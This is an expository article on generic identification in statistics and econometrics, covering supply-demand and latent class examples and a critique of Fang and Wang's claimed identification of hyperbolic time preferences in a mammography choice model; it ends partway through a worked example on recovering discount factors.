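# Generic Identification, and Why It Can Hold for Models That No Data Could Pin Down

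## What it means for data to identify a parameter

In statistics and econometrics, a parameter is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the full distribution of the data. Identification concerns what unlimited data would settle, so it ignores sampling error. Economists encountered the problem of identification early in the twentieth century, when they tried to recover supply and demand curves from market data. The problem arises whenever someone tries to infer something hidden from behaviour, such as how heavily a consumer discounts the future or what goal an agent is pursuing.

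For many models nobody can prove that every parameter value is identified, often because some values are not. Researchers then tend to prove the weaker result that the parameter is *generically* identified, which means it is identified at almost all values. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, which has no length, area or volume in the space being considered, as a line has no area in a plane. The usefulness of this result depends on what "almost all" ranges over and on whether the exceptions include values that matter. Under one definition of "generic", a model can be generically identified even if none of its parameter values is identified.

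### Supply, demand and rain

The textbook case is a market for a single good. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, supposed that price and quantity in each period lie where a straight demand line crosses a straight supply line, and that both lines shift at random from period to period. An economist who plots the records can choose almost any downward slope for demand and almost any upward slope for supply, draw lines with those slopes through every point, and attribute the spread of the points to the shifts, however many records she has. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation, and presents the sum as the demand equation. If the slopes still have the right signs, no statistical analysis can expose him, because any data that satisfy the true equations also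 satisfy the mixture.

Now suppose that rainfall affects the supply of the crop but not the demand for it, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. Mixing any of the supply equation into the demand equation would bring in rainfall, which the model does not allow there. No such mixture can pass for the demand equation, so the demand line is identified. When rain moves supply, price and quantity move along the demand line, and the ratio of the two movements is its slope. The supply line is still not identified.

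Koopmans noted one exception. If rain has no effect on supply, which the model permits, the ratio is zero over zero and the data cannot identify the parameter. Zero is a single point among all the values that the effect of rain might take.

### The definition

Formally, a model maps each value of a parameter θ, which may be one number or many, to a probability distribution of the observable data. Two values are observationally equivalent if they map to the same distribution. A value is identified if no other value is observationally equivalent to it, and the model is identified if every value is identified, which means that the map is one-to-one. These ideas go back to *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950).

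The parameter values consistent with the data form the identified set, and point identification means that this set has one member. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give an example in *identification*, an entry in an economics dictionary. Suppose X is normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂. If the data fix this difference at 3, the identified set is the line of all pairs (μ₁, μ₂) with μ₁ − μ₂ = 3. The difference and the variance of X are identified, but the pair is not. Adding an assumption such as μ₂ = 3μ₁ would reduce the line to a point.

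Koopmans split inference into two steps, one from the observations to their probability distribution and one from that distribution to the parameters. Sampling error arises in the first step, and more data reduce it. Identification concerns only the second step and takes the distribution as known, so it involves no sampling error. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe this as the difference between "how" to learn from data and "what" one can learn.

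Identification logically comes before estimation. If two parameter values imply the same distribution of the data, an estimator that converges to one of them when it is true will also converge to it when the other is true. No estimator can then be consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value whatever that value is. The converse, that an identified parameter has a consistent estimator, nearly holds. Dufour and Hsiao mention pathological models that are identified but have no consistent estimator, and *Identifiability and Consistent Estimability in Econometric Models* (Deistler and Seifert, 1978) gives conditions under which identifiability and the existence of a consistent estimator coincide almost everywhere.

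Identification is always relative to a model, so a researcher can usually obtain it by assuming more. Koopmans and Reiersol thought that scientific honesty required assumptions to come from prior knowledge, and perhaps from simplicity, rather than from the wish to identify a particular parameter.

If a parameter value is not identified, neither are the values equivalent to it, meaning those that produce the same distribution. The parameter values therefore divide into identified and unidentified ones, and the distributions that the model can produce divide correspondingly into those that determine the parameter value and those that do not. The corresponding sets can differ in size, because a large set of parameter values can produce a tiny set of distributions.

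### Almost all of what?

Suppose the data are a single number, the probability p that an agent chooses some option, and the model has a single parameter θ, which can be any real number.

Let p = 1/(1 + exp(θ)). As θ rises, p falls steadily from near 1 to near 0, so each value of p corresponds to exactly one θ, given by θ = ln((1 − p)/p). The parameter θ is therefore identified everywhere, whether one counts over parameters or over data.

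Now suppose p equals θ when θ lies between 0 and 1, p = 0 for every θ below 0, and p = 1 for every θ above 1. Any p strictly between 0 and 1 determines θ. Only p = 0 and p = 1 do not, and two points have no length, so θ is identified for almost all p. In the parameter space, however, the exceptions are two half-lines of infinite length. If θ were drawn from a standard normal distribution, the chance that it would be identified is only about 34%. The map sends most of the parameter space to two points of the data space, and a measure on the data space does not reflect how many parameters share those points.

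Abbring and Daljord (2019) used these two examples in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* to argue against a proof in which "almost all" meant almost all conceivable data, whether or not the model could produce them.

In the last example, the data depend on θ only through its square. *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), a short note in *Econometrics*, considers observations that are normal with mean θ² and variance one. The values 2 and −2 imply the same distribution, as do any other number and its negative. Zero is the only value that does not share its distribution with another, so θ is identified only at zero, and therefore almost nowhere on the real line.

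Yet the failure is mild, because the only other value that implies the same data as θ = 2 is −2, and no value close to 2 does. A value with no such neighbor is *locally* identified, and here every value is, including zero. Local identification is often good enough when we can use outside knowledge to choose among the candidates. For example, if we know that θ is positive, we can restrict the parameter space to the positive numbers, where squaring is one-to-one, so the data identify θ.

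Local identification is also much easier to check, usually with the information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Rothenberg (1971) showed in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identified exactly when this matrix is nonsingular (for a single parameter, when the information is not zero). In the squared example the information is 4θ², which is positive everywhere except at θ = 0, the only value that is globally identified. This doesn't contradict Rothenberg's result, which requires the rank of the matrix to be constant near the point being checked, because the rank changes at zero. But it does show that a rank condition can't be relied on to determine global identification.

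"Generic" usually means "almost everywhere" in the parameter space. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen terms for identification, Lewbel (2018) calls a parameter generically identified if the set of values that are observationally equivalent to some other value has measure zero in that space. The logistic example meets this definition, but the cut-off and squared examples do not.

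Lewbel interprets generic identification by imagining that the true parameter is drawn at random, with every value equally likely. Generic identification then means that the probability of drawing an unidentified value is zero. (On an unbounded space no uniform draw exists, but a draw from any distribution with a continuous density gives the same answer.) Lewbel treats the property as an intermediate step toward point identification, which may be too hard to prove but is more reasonable to assume once generic identification has been shown.

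The weak spot in this picture is its assumption of a random draw. The true parameter values may not come from a continuous density, and researchers' hypotheses certainly do not. Researchers favor special values: an effect of exactly zero, two groups that are exactly alike, a distribution that is exactly normal. Koopmans and Reiersol give an example of the last kind. Two variables have a linear relationship, and the researcher observes each with a normally distributed error. The data can determine the slope unless the true explanatory variable is itself normal. Lewbel cites this as a case where it is fair to speak of generic identification, provided that the set of distributions under consideration is large enough. That seems right, but the exception, the normal distribution, is the one an applied researcher would probably assume first.

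### Why the exceptions are often thin

The definition of identification allows failure to be common, as the squared example shows. In many models failure is still rare, usually because a polynomial that is not identically zero equals zero only on a set of measure zero. Mityagin (2015) proves this for all real analytic functions in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*. These are the functions that equal their own power series near each point, and they include polynomials, exponentials and sines.

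An appendix to *The probability of entanglement* (2007) proves that the function's zeros have zero volume. The proof divides the space into parallel lines, in a direction along which the function does not vanish identically. On each line it is a function of one variable, and its zeros are isolated points with zero total length. Integrating these lengths over all the lines gives zero volume.

A 2 × 2 matrix with entries a, b, c and d is singular when ad − bc = 0. For any given b, c and nonzero d, exactly one value of a makes the matrix singular, a = bc/d. The matrices with d = 0 have zero volume in the four-dimensional space of all 2 × 2 matrices, so the singular matrices as a whole also have zero volume. If the entries are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that the matrix is singular is zero.

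This gives a way to prove generic identification. It is enough to find a polynomial D(θ) such that θ is identified whenever D(θ) is not zero, and a single value of θ at which D is not zero. That value shows that D is not identically zero, so D is nonzero almost everywhere, and θ is therefore identified almost everywhere. Because D is a function of the parameters, "almost everywhere" refers to the parameter space, as generic identification requires.

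The recipe establishes only the kind of identification that a nonzero D guarantees. In the squared example, an obvious choice for D is the derivative of θ², which is 2θ and vanishes only at zero. A nonzero derivative guarantees only local identification, so the argument correctly shows that almost every θ is locally identified, even though almost none is identified. If D vanishes everywhere, the argument shows nothing.

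### Latent class models

The latent class model is a case where the recipe works and where one can see exactly what it leaves out. In this model, each person answering a set of questions belongs to one of r unseen classes, and the answers to different questions are independent within each class. Researchers use these models in medical diagnosis, educational testing and bacterial classification. The parameters are each class's share of the population and the probability of each answer within each class.

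Strictly speaking, these parameters are never identified, because swapping the names of the classes doesn't change the data. Statisticians therefore ask only for identification up to relabelling. This can still fail, for instance when two classes answer every question alike, because then only the sum of their shares affects the data.

The smallest workable case has two classes and three yes/no questions. The first class has share π, and the classes differ by d₁, d₂ and d₃ in their probabilities of answering "yes" to questions 1, 2 and 3. The covariance between the answers to questions 1 and 2 is π(1 − π)d₁d₂, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. The average product of all three answers' deviations from their means is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃. Dividing the square of this quantity by the product of the three covariances cancels the d's and leaves 1/(π(1 − π)) − 4, which determines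 π up to a swap of labels. The other parameters then follow.

The division is valid only if no d is zero. If both classes answer question 3 alike (d₃ = 0), that question carries no information about class, and the researcher must recover five unknowns from the answers to the other two questions, whose joint distribution has only three free numbers. So, with both classes present, the exceptional set is the set of parameter values where at least one question fails to distinguish the classes. It is the zero set of the polynomial d₁d₂d₃, and it has measure zero.

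Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, used an older theorem by J. Kruskal to prove a general result of this kind. Each of three observed variables has a matrix with one row of answer probabilities per class. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If there are r classes and the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the parameters are identified up to relabelling. With two classes the sum must be 6, which requires the two rows to differ in all three matrices, the same condition as above. When there are more than three questions, Allman and colleagues divide them into three groups and treat each group as one variable with many possible values. For yes/no questions, generic identification then holds if the number of questions is at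 least 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. Two classes therefore need three questions, three or four classes need five, and five to eight classes need seven.

A model can have fewer parameters than the data have free numbers and still not be identified. Allman and colleagues discuss an example from Goodman with three classes and four yes/no questions. The model has 14 parameters, and the joint distribution of the four answers has 15 free numbers. But the distributions the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so a typical one comes from a whole curve of parameter values, and the model is identified almost nowhere. Adding a fifth question makes it identified almost everywhere.

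Allman and colleagues think generic identifiability is generally enough in practice. Statisticians had used these models for decades while knowing that some parameter values were unidentified, and the thinness of the exceptional set would explain why they rarely ran into trouble. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) goes further and calls the distinction between strict and generic identifiability negligible for practical data analysis. In that paper's model, generic identifiability requires more than twice as many observed variables as hidden yes/no traits, while strict identifiability requires at least three times as many.

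*Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) notes that guarantees of recovering the parameter may deteriorate as the true value approaches the exceptional set, and states its results only for closed, bounded regions that do not touch that set.

A more serious difficulty arises when the design of a questionnaire restricts the model. In diagnostic testing, experts specify in advance which skills each question requires. For example, researchers at the Educational Testing Service analysed two forms of the reading section of the TOEFL, an English test, in which experts had coded each of about 40 questions for four skills, such as knowing word meanings or connecting information. Under the simplest of the models used for such tests, students who differ only in a skill that a question does not require have the same chance of answering it correctly. The generic theorem sets aside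 such equalities as coincidences of probability zero, but this model assumes them. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models*, point out that these restrictions confine the whole model to a measure-zero subset of the unrestricted parameter space, so the theorem of Allman and colleagues does not apply to it. The restricted model may still be identified, and Gu and Xu give conditions on the test design under which it is. They needed a new proof for this, with the restricted set as the parameter space.

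## Fang and Wang's proof that time preferences are generically identified

A diagnostic test can confine its model to a small part of the parameter space that a general theorem excludes. The same problem can occur in the space of data sets, where it is harder to notice. Fang and Wang (2015) ran into it in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, where they wanted to know why some women skip mammograms. They had to infer from choices alone how people weigh the future, and they offered a proof that almost all data sets make this possible, but the proof excludes every data set that their model can produce.

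A mammogram can find breast cancer before symptoms appear, and the American Cancer Society recommended one every year from the age of 40. In the survey that Fang and Wang used, about a quarter of women aged 51 to 64 had not had one. The scan is unpleasant now and any benefit comes later, so these women may give too much weight to the present, or they may just dislike the scan a great deal. The identification problem is that both explanations predict the same missed mammograms.

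### A model of putting things off

In the standard economic model, an agent multiplies a payoff k periods away by δᵏ. A present-biased agent multiplies it by βδᵏ instead, with β below one, and leaves today's payoff at full weight. The extra factor makes her plans inconsistent. Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, and a scan causes a woman 6 units of discomfort and brings a benefit worth 8 one period later. Today she values the benefit at 0.7 × 0.9 × 8, or about 5.0, which is less than the discomfort, so she stays at home. If she plans the scan for next period, she values the discomfort at about 3.8 and the benefit, now two periods away, at about 4.5, so she intends to go. But when next period arrives, the discomfort again has full weight and outweighs the benefit, so she stays at home again.

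A sophisticated woman foresees this and a naive one does not. Fang and Wang allow for anything in between by adding a third parameter, β̃, the present bias she expects her future selves to have. She is sophisticated if β̃ = β, fully naive if β̃ = 1, and partially naive otherwise.

The rest is a standard dynamic discrete choice model. In each period the agent finds herself in a state x, such as being in bad health on a middling income, and picks one of a few options. Option i brings a payoff uᵢ(x) plus a random shock that she sees and the researcher does not. It also affects the probabilities of next period's states, which she knows correctly. There are finitely many observed states, the horizon is infinite, and nothing in the problem changes with the date. Leaving the shock aside, the value of option i in state x is

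Wᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + βδ × (the expected value of V in the next state, given x and i),

where V is the long-run value that she attaches to arriving in a state. She takes the option with the highest sum of Wᵢ(x) and shock. Fang and Wang assume that the shocks are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution, the type 1 extreme value distribution, because the probability of choosing option i, written Pᵢ(x), is then proportional to exp(Wᵢ(x)).

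Hotz and Miller had shown in 1993 how to run this relation backwards. If option 1 is having the scan and option 0 is not having it, then

ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)) = W₁(x) − W₀(x).

The left side is observable. If 76% of women in some state have the scan, the value of having it exceeds the value of going without by ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15, in units set by the spread of the shocks. Another known distribution of shocks would change the formula, but the inversion would still work. So choice data give one difference in value for each state and each option other than the reference option.

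The observed choices do not show how much of that difference comes from the present payoff and how much from the future. Economists usually set the payoff of the reference option to zero in every state, a convention that this kind of choice data cannot test. Even then, a researcher can pick almost any discount factor and attribute whatever the future does not explain to the current payoff. For a time-consistent agent, given any δ, exactly one set of payoffs reproduces the observed choices. Fang and Wang warn that, for a partially naive agent, a given triple (β, β̃, δ) might be compatible with no set of payoffs or with several.

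Partial naivety causes the trouble because V depends on what the agent thinks she will do later. She believes that her next self will rank the options by

Zᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + β̃δ × (the expected value of V in the next state, given x and i),

which has β̃ where Wᵢ(x) has β. If she is sophisticated, Z and W coincide, so her expected behaviour is her actual behaviour and the researcher can read it off the data. If she is partially naive, the researcher observes what she does but never what she expects to do, and has to work out the latter from the model.

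### Women who differ only in their prospects

Fang and Wang use an exclusion restriction, as the crop market example did with rain. They split the state into x_r, which affects the current payoff, and x_e, which affects only the chances of future states. Suppose two women have the same health and income, but one's mother died young. By assumption, the scan is equally unpleasant for both, but their prospects differ. If neither cared about the future, they would have the scan equally often, so any gap between them reflects how they weigh the future.

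That gives some information about discounting in general, but it is less obvious whether it can separate three discounting parameters. In the working-paper version of the article, Fang and Wang (2010) argue informally that it can. A sophisticated agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 puts a weight of 0.63 on the next period, and so does a time-consistent agent with a discount factor of 0.63. On the period after that, the sophisticated agent puts a weight of 0.7 × 0.81, or about 0.57, and the time-consistent agent puts 0.63², or about 0.40. Because the two agents weight the more distant future differently, variables that shift prospects should reveal the difference. To separate β̃ from β, Fang and Wang point to the gap between Z and W, which exists only if the agent misjudges her future selves. They also note that the parameters enter the model's equations in three combinations, β̃δ, (1 − β̃)δ and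 β̃/β, from which all three parameters can be recovered. For example, the first two combinations sum to δ.

The parameters affect choices in different ways, which is a good reason to hope for identification. But a quite different triple of parameter values, paired with different payoffs, might still fit the same choices.

In the same working paper, Fang and Wang estimated the model with data from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that interviews older Americans every two years. They used 12,307 pairs of consecutive interviews with 7,021 women between 1996 and 2008, so a period in the model lasts two years. They let the payoff of the scan depend on health and income. Other variables could affect only the future: age, race, marriage, schooling, insurance, and the longevity and schooling of the woman's mother. In a second version, they used the father's longevity and schooling instead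 of the mother's.

Some of these restrictions are easier to believe than others. Insurance lowers the price of a mammogram, so it's odd to assume that it doesn't affect the current payoff. The assumption is more plausible for parents' longevity. A woman whose mother was alive or had died after 70 was less likely to die within two years, and also less likely to have had a mammogram. Fathers' longevity had a similar link to survival, but daughters of long-lived fathers were slightly *more* likely to have had a mammogram.

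In the version with mothers, Fang and Wang estimated β at 0.72 and δ at 0.72 per two-year period, or about 0.85 a year. In the version with fathers, they estimated β at 0.75 and δ at 0.80. Their estimate of β̃ was 0.9999 in both, almost the highest value the model allows, so the women would be present-biased and almost wholly unaware of it. Fang and Wang then used the model to predict how many women would have scans if they knew their own bias, and how many would if they had no present bias. In the version with mothers, knowing the bias raised the share from 76.1% to 78.0%. Removing the bias raised it to 82.0%, which would eliminate about a quarter of the missed scans. In the version with fathers, the corresponding shares were 77.9%, 78.7% and 81.0%, so removing the bias had only about half the effect.

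These figures are informative about time preferences only if no other parameter values would have fitted equally well. To provide some evidence on this, Fang and Wang simulated choices from a model with β = 0.6, β̃ = 0.7 and δ = 0.8, and checked whether their estimators recovered those values. With 240,000 observations, the preferred estimator gave averages of 0.59, 0.70 and 0.82, and the estimates clustered more tightly as the samples grew, as one would expect if the parameters are identified. With 12,500 observations, about the size of the real sample, the estimates of β had a standard deviation of 0.16. But the simulations cover only one set of parameter values in one environment, with payoffs that Fang and Wang forced to be linear, so a general result needs a proof.

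### Proposition 2 and its equations

Fang and Wang's general result, Proposition 2 in the published article, is that all the model's parameters are "generically identified" given enough exclusion restrictions. They did not define the term, but they explained it as identification "for almost all data sets generated by the assumed hyperbolic discounting model". The proof, in an online appendix, works by counting equations and unknowns.

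Let I be the number of options besides the reference option, R the number of values of the payoff-relevant state, and E the number of values of the excluded variable. The number of observed states is then X = RE. The smallest interesting case has two options (I = 1), two values of the payoff-relevant state, and three values of the excluded variable.

| Quantity | In general | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
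| Observed states | X = RE | 6 |
| Equations from inverting the choice probabilities | IX | 6 |
| Equations from the exclusion restrictions | I(E − 1)R | 4 |
| Unknown payoffs | IX | 6 |
| Unknown discounting parameters | 3 | 3 |
| Free numbers in the data | IX + (I + 1)X(X − 1) | 66 |

The first six equations match the model's value differences to the observed choices. The other four require payoffs to be equal in states that differ only in the excluded variable, with two equalities for each payoff-relevant state. That makes 10 equations in 9 unknowns. The data consist of six choice probabilities, one per state, and 60 transition probabilities. Each combination of the six states and two options has a distribution over six next states, which takes five free numbers to describe.

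The same count is easier to see if we impose the equalities from the start. This leaves two free payoffs, one for each payoff-relevant state. The transition probabilities are known from the data, so two payoffs and three discounting parameters must account for six choice probabilities.

Fang and Wang required IER to be at least 4, but Abbring and Daljord found that, in counting the exclusion restrictions, they had overlooked some unknowns that came with them. The correct condition is that I(E − 1)R is at least 4. The difference matters in small cases. With two options, two payoff-relevant states and two values of the excluded variable, the original condition holds, but the four choice probabilities cannot in general determine the five free parameters. Abbring and Daljord corrected the condition before criticising the result, so their main objections do not depend on this slip.

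### The transversality theorem

Having more equations than unknowns, Fang and Wang used the transversality theorem, a result from differential topology that they took from a 1985 textbook by Mas-Colell. The whole system has the form F(a, b) = 0, where a lists the n unknown parameters, b lists the s numbers that make up the data, and F has m components, one per equation. In the worked case, n = 9, m = 10 and s = 66.

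The theorem assumes that F is smooth enough and that, wherever F(a, b) = 0, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to both a and b has rank m. This means that the m equations respond independently to small changes in a and b together. Then, for every b outside a set of measure zero, the matrix of derivatives with respect to a alone also has rank m wherever F(a, b) = 0, so the equations respond independently to small changes in a even when b is held fixed.

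For example, in the single equation a² − b = 0, the derivative with respect to b is −1, so the rank condition holds everywhere. The theorem then implies that, for almost every b, the derivative with respect to a, which is 2a, is not zero at any solution. It is zero only at a = 0, so the one exceptional value is b = 0. The theorem doesn't determine how many solutions there are. There are none when b is negative and two when b is positive.

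Now suppose there are more equations than unknowns, so m > n. The matrix of derivatives with respect to a has n columns, so its rank is at most n and cannot be m. But the theorem says that, for almost every b, the rank is m at every solution. Almost every b therefore has no solution. For example, three lines drawn at random in a plane almost surely have no point in common.

Fang and Wang also concluded that time preferences are generically identified. Their proof shows that, if the rank condition holds, almost all conceivable data are consistent with no parameter value. But they assumed that the model generated the data, so at least one parameter value must fit the data. They inferred that no parameter values fit "except the true primitives", which are therefore identified.

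### Where the proof fails

The last step combines two statements that hold for different values of b. No parameter value fits b when b lies outside a set of measure zero, and some parameter value fits b when b is in the range of the model. The range therefore lies entirely inside that set of measure zero, where the theorem guarantees nothing. For b in the range, the theorem allows one solution, five solutions or a whole curve of them.

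In the worked case, if the rank condition holds, the pairs (a, b) that satisfy all the equations form a surface of 9 + 66 − 10 = 65 dimensions. Projecting that surface onto the data gives the range of the model, which contains every data set that women behaving as the model describes could produce. The range therefore has at most 65 dimensions in a space of 66.

Under the definition of "almost all" used in the proof, Proposition 2 means that each data set in the model's range has a unique parameter value, except for a set of measure zero. Because the entire range has measure zero, the proposition covers no data sets and is only vacuously true, which is why Abbring and Daljord call it void rather than false. The final half-sentence of the proof, however, is plainly mistaken. The theorem implies that almost all data have no corresponding parameter value, which does not justify adding the true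 one back.

Fang and Wang also never verified the rank condition. They wrote that it could be checked in the same way as a similar condition in the proof of their Proposition 1, but they had not checked that one either. Their proof does not show that the model is identified in either case, because the model's range lies in the exceptional set if the condition holds, and the theorem does not apply if it fails.

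The proposition's assumptions contained a warning sign. Besides equal payoffs, Fang and Wang required that the excluded variable change the transition probabilities for some option. Anyone trying to learn about discounting would want this, because a variable that doesn't affect people's prospects can't show how they value the future. But two lists of probabilities picked from the space of all conceivable data are almost never exactly equal, so almost all data meet the requirement automatically. Abbring and Daljord remark that it therefore cannot be necessary for the proposition. If a definition of "almost all" makes the central economic condition redundant, it is a poor guide to when the economic argument holds.

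### Two models that pass the same test

The proof would apply to any smooth system with more equations than unknowns that satisfies the rank condition, because it uses nothing specific to mammograms, discounting or choice. Abbring and Daljord therefore apply it to two linear models simple enough to solve by eye.

In the first model, the data are two numbers and there is one parameter a, with b₁ = a and b₂ = a, like two error-free readings of the same quantity. Each equation contains its own data point, so the two equations respond independently to changes in the data, and the rank condition holds. The theorem implies that almost all pairs (b₁, b₂) fit no value of a. This is right because a pair fits only if b₁ = b₂, and those pairs form a diagonal line in the plane, which has no area. For every pair on the line, a is the common value, so the model is identified everywhere.

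In the second example, the data are three error-free readings of the sum of two parameters, so b₁, b₂ and b₃ all equal a₁ + a₂. As before, each equation contains its own data point and the rank condition holds, but almost all data fit no parameter values, because the three readings have to agree. The data that the model can produce lie on a line in three-dimensional space. If all three readings are 5, the parameters may be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4, or −10 and 15. The data determine only the sum, so the model is not identified at any parameter values.

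Both models are generically identified in the sense of Proposition 2. Following Fang and Wang's proof line by line for the second model would lead to the false conclusion that a₁ and a₂ are identified. So the last step is invalid in general, and the proof uses no special feature of the mammography model that would make the step valid there.

The examples also show that the proof should have examined the rank of the derivatives with respect to the parameters, with the data held fixed. For local identification, it is enough that this rank equals the number of parameters at the true parameter values. The rank is 1 in both examples. The first model has one parameter, so rank 1 is full rank and small changes in a always show up in the data. The second has two, and raising a₁ while lowering a₂ by the same amount changes nothing. The transversality theorem is about whether the rank equals the number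 of equations, which is impossible in either model.

Economists usually welcome having more equations than unknowns, because a model that fits only a small set of possible data makes predictions that could fail. In the first example, two unequal readings would refute the model. But under the definition in Fang and Wang's proof, any model whose range has measure zero is generically identified, whether or not the data determine its parameters. The measure on the data gives zero weight to everything such a model can produce, whereas in the cut-off model of the previous section it gave zero weight only to the data produced by unidentified parameter values.

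A more generous reading of Proposition 2 is that, because it starts from the data sets that the model can generate, "almost all" should perhaps mean almost all of those data sets. One could measure size on the 65-dimensional sheet itself, or draw parameters at random and look at the resulting data. On this reading the proposition has content and may be true, but the proof does not bear on it, because the transversality theorem only establishes results about data off the sheet. Choosing a suitable measure on the sheet also requires knowing which data the model can produce, which is itself a substantial question. Abbring and Daljord think this is one reason to define genericity in the parameter space instead.

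They mention earlier work that could guide such a proof. But they have reservations about any generic result whose exceptional set nobody can describe, because that set may contain the models economists use most, as it does for hedonic models of prices. The recipe from the previous section might yield a modest result about the model's own parameters, at least local identification, if the choice probabilities are analytic functions of those parameters. In the worked case, which has two payoffs and three discounting parameters, one would need a single parameter value at which the derivatives have rank 5.

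### How far the claim travelled, and where it stands

Abbring and Daljord published their comment in 2020 in the *International Economic Review*, where the original article had appeared. They wrote that the literature often cited Fang and Wang for analysing the identification of time preferences, and they listed nine papers from 2012 to 2018 that did so, including articles in the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and *Marketing Science*. More than half of the nine came out before the 2015 article, so they must have relied on earlier versions. The main text of the 2010 version has the informal argument but no Proposition 2. The list is therefore better evidence that economists believed the problem was solved than that they had used this proposition.

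In 2025, EconPapers, an index of economics research that misses many citations, recorded only 16 citations of the published article, 22 of the working paper and one of the comment. Fang and Wang do not seem to have published a reply. Abbring and Daljord thank Fang for comments and discussion, so he knew of the criticism before it was published.

The mammography model may still be identified even though the proposition is void, and Abbring and Daljord have since leaned towards thinking that it is. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study a version of the model with sophisticated agents and find that exclusion restrictions of the same type usually narrow β and δ down to finitely many pairs. They write that their results confirm that a related model of welfare benefits by Chan is identified, "and possibly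 also the one in Fang and Wang". The text dates from May 2020, shortly before Daljord's death, and his co-authors posted it five years later. In an earlier draft, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2019) also write "possibly", and they praise Fang and Wang for "an excellent empirical model of present biased preferences".

The evidence supports little more than "possibly". The method for sophisticated agents relies on the researcher observing the same behaviour that the agents expect of themselves, so it does not readily extend to agents who misjudge themselves. Yet naivety was half of what Fang and Wang set out to measure, and their estimate of β̃ implied that the women were almost completely naive.

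Abbring and colleagues also ask whether the model always has a solution, a question that comes before identification. The agent's plan must be a best response to what she expects her later selves to do. Fang and Wang cited a proof by Peeters that such a plan exists, but that proof assumes finitely many states, whereas the payoff shocks in their model vary continuously. Abbring and colleagues supply a proof for sophisticated agents. It seems to carry over to partially naive ones, because such an agent expects her future selves to act as a sophisticated agent with bias β̃ would, and responds to that. The proof does not show that the plan is unique. The same parameter value might support several patterns of choice, whereas the textbook definition of identification assumes that the model maps each parameter value to a single distribution of data.

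## Recovering a discount factor from choices in states with equal payoffs

As the mammography example showed, any discount factor fits a time-consistent agent's choices if we can adjust the payoffs to match. Rust proved this for dynamic discrete choice models in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar gave the standard version of the result in 2002. The identified set for δ is therefore [0, 1) whatever the data, and the model is not identified at any parameter value.

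Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most studies fix the discount factor δ at a value between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

The other way to identify the discount factor δ is to assume something about payoffs. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) derive from each exclusion restriction one equation in which δ is the only unknown. A researcher can solve the equation to find which discount factors remain possible. The paper appeared in 2020, the same year as their comment on Fang and Wang's void proposition, but takes a different approach.

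### From the negative result to an equation

The proof of the negative result is a recipe for computing payoffs, and the same recipe leads to the equation. Take an agent without present bias who chooses between option 1 and a reference option 0 that pays nothing in any state. Let m(x) = −ln P₀(x). With extreme value shocks, the value of arriving in state x is

V(x) = W₀(x) + m(x),

which is the value of the reference option plus the value of being free to choose something else. If she almost always picks option 0, that freedom is worth little and m(x) is close to zero.

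Option 0 pays nothing now, so W₀(x) is just δ times the expected V of the next state. Let V and m stand for the lists of these numbers over all states, and let Q₀ be the matrix of transition probabilities under option 0, so that Q₀m is what she can expect m to be one period later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

V = m + δQ₀m + δ²Q₀²m + …

Everything on the right except δ is data. Once the researcher picks a δ she knows V, and the payoff of option 1 follows:

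u₁(x) = ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)) − δ(Q₁(x) − Q₀(x))V,

where Q₁(x) and Q₀(x) are the probabilities of next period's states after each option. This produces exactly one payoff for each state, for any δ at all, which is the negative result.

Now suppose the researcher knows that option 1 pays the same in two states, a and b. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes the payoffs:

ln(P₁(a)/P₀(a)) − ln(P₁(b)/P₀(b)) = δD(m + δQ₀m + δ²Q₀²m + …),

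where D = Q₁(a) − Q₀(a) − Q₁(b) + Q₀(b). The left side is the gap between the agent's choices in the two states. On the right, D records how differently option 1 changes her prospects in the two states, and D times the series is the resulting difference in what is at stake. So the choice gap equals δ times the difference in future stakes. Every δ that solves the equation fits all the data, with payoffs that obey the restriction, and no other δ does.

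Magnac and Thesmar had proposed their own restriction, which in effect keeps only the first term of the series. They assumed that two states have the same "current value", which is the value of choosing option 1 now and option 0 next period, minus the value of choosing option 0 in both periods, with optimal choices afterwards in either case. The equation is then linear in δ and has one solution. But it is hard to say when two states would have equal current values, because these depend on future payoffs as well as present ones. Applied economists have often cited the result as if it concerned present payoffs alone. Abbring and Daljord quote a 2016 study of neighbourhood choice in *Econometrica* that credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that a variable identifies the model if it shifts expectations but not current utility, which is not true in general.

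### Two discount factors that fit the same choices

Abbring and Daljord show this with a three-state example in which option 1 has the same payoff in states 1 and 2.

| State | Probability of choosing option 1 | Chances of states 1, 2, 3 after option 1 | Chances of states 1, 2, 3 after option 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 |
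| 3 | 0.10 | not needed | 0, 1, 0 |

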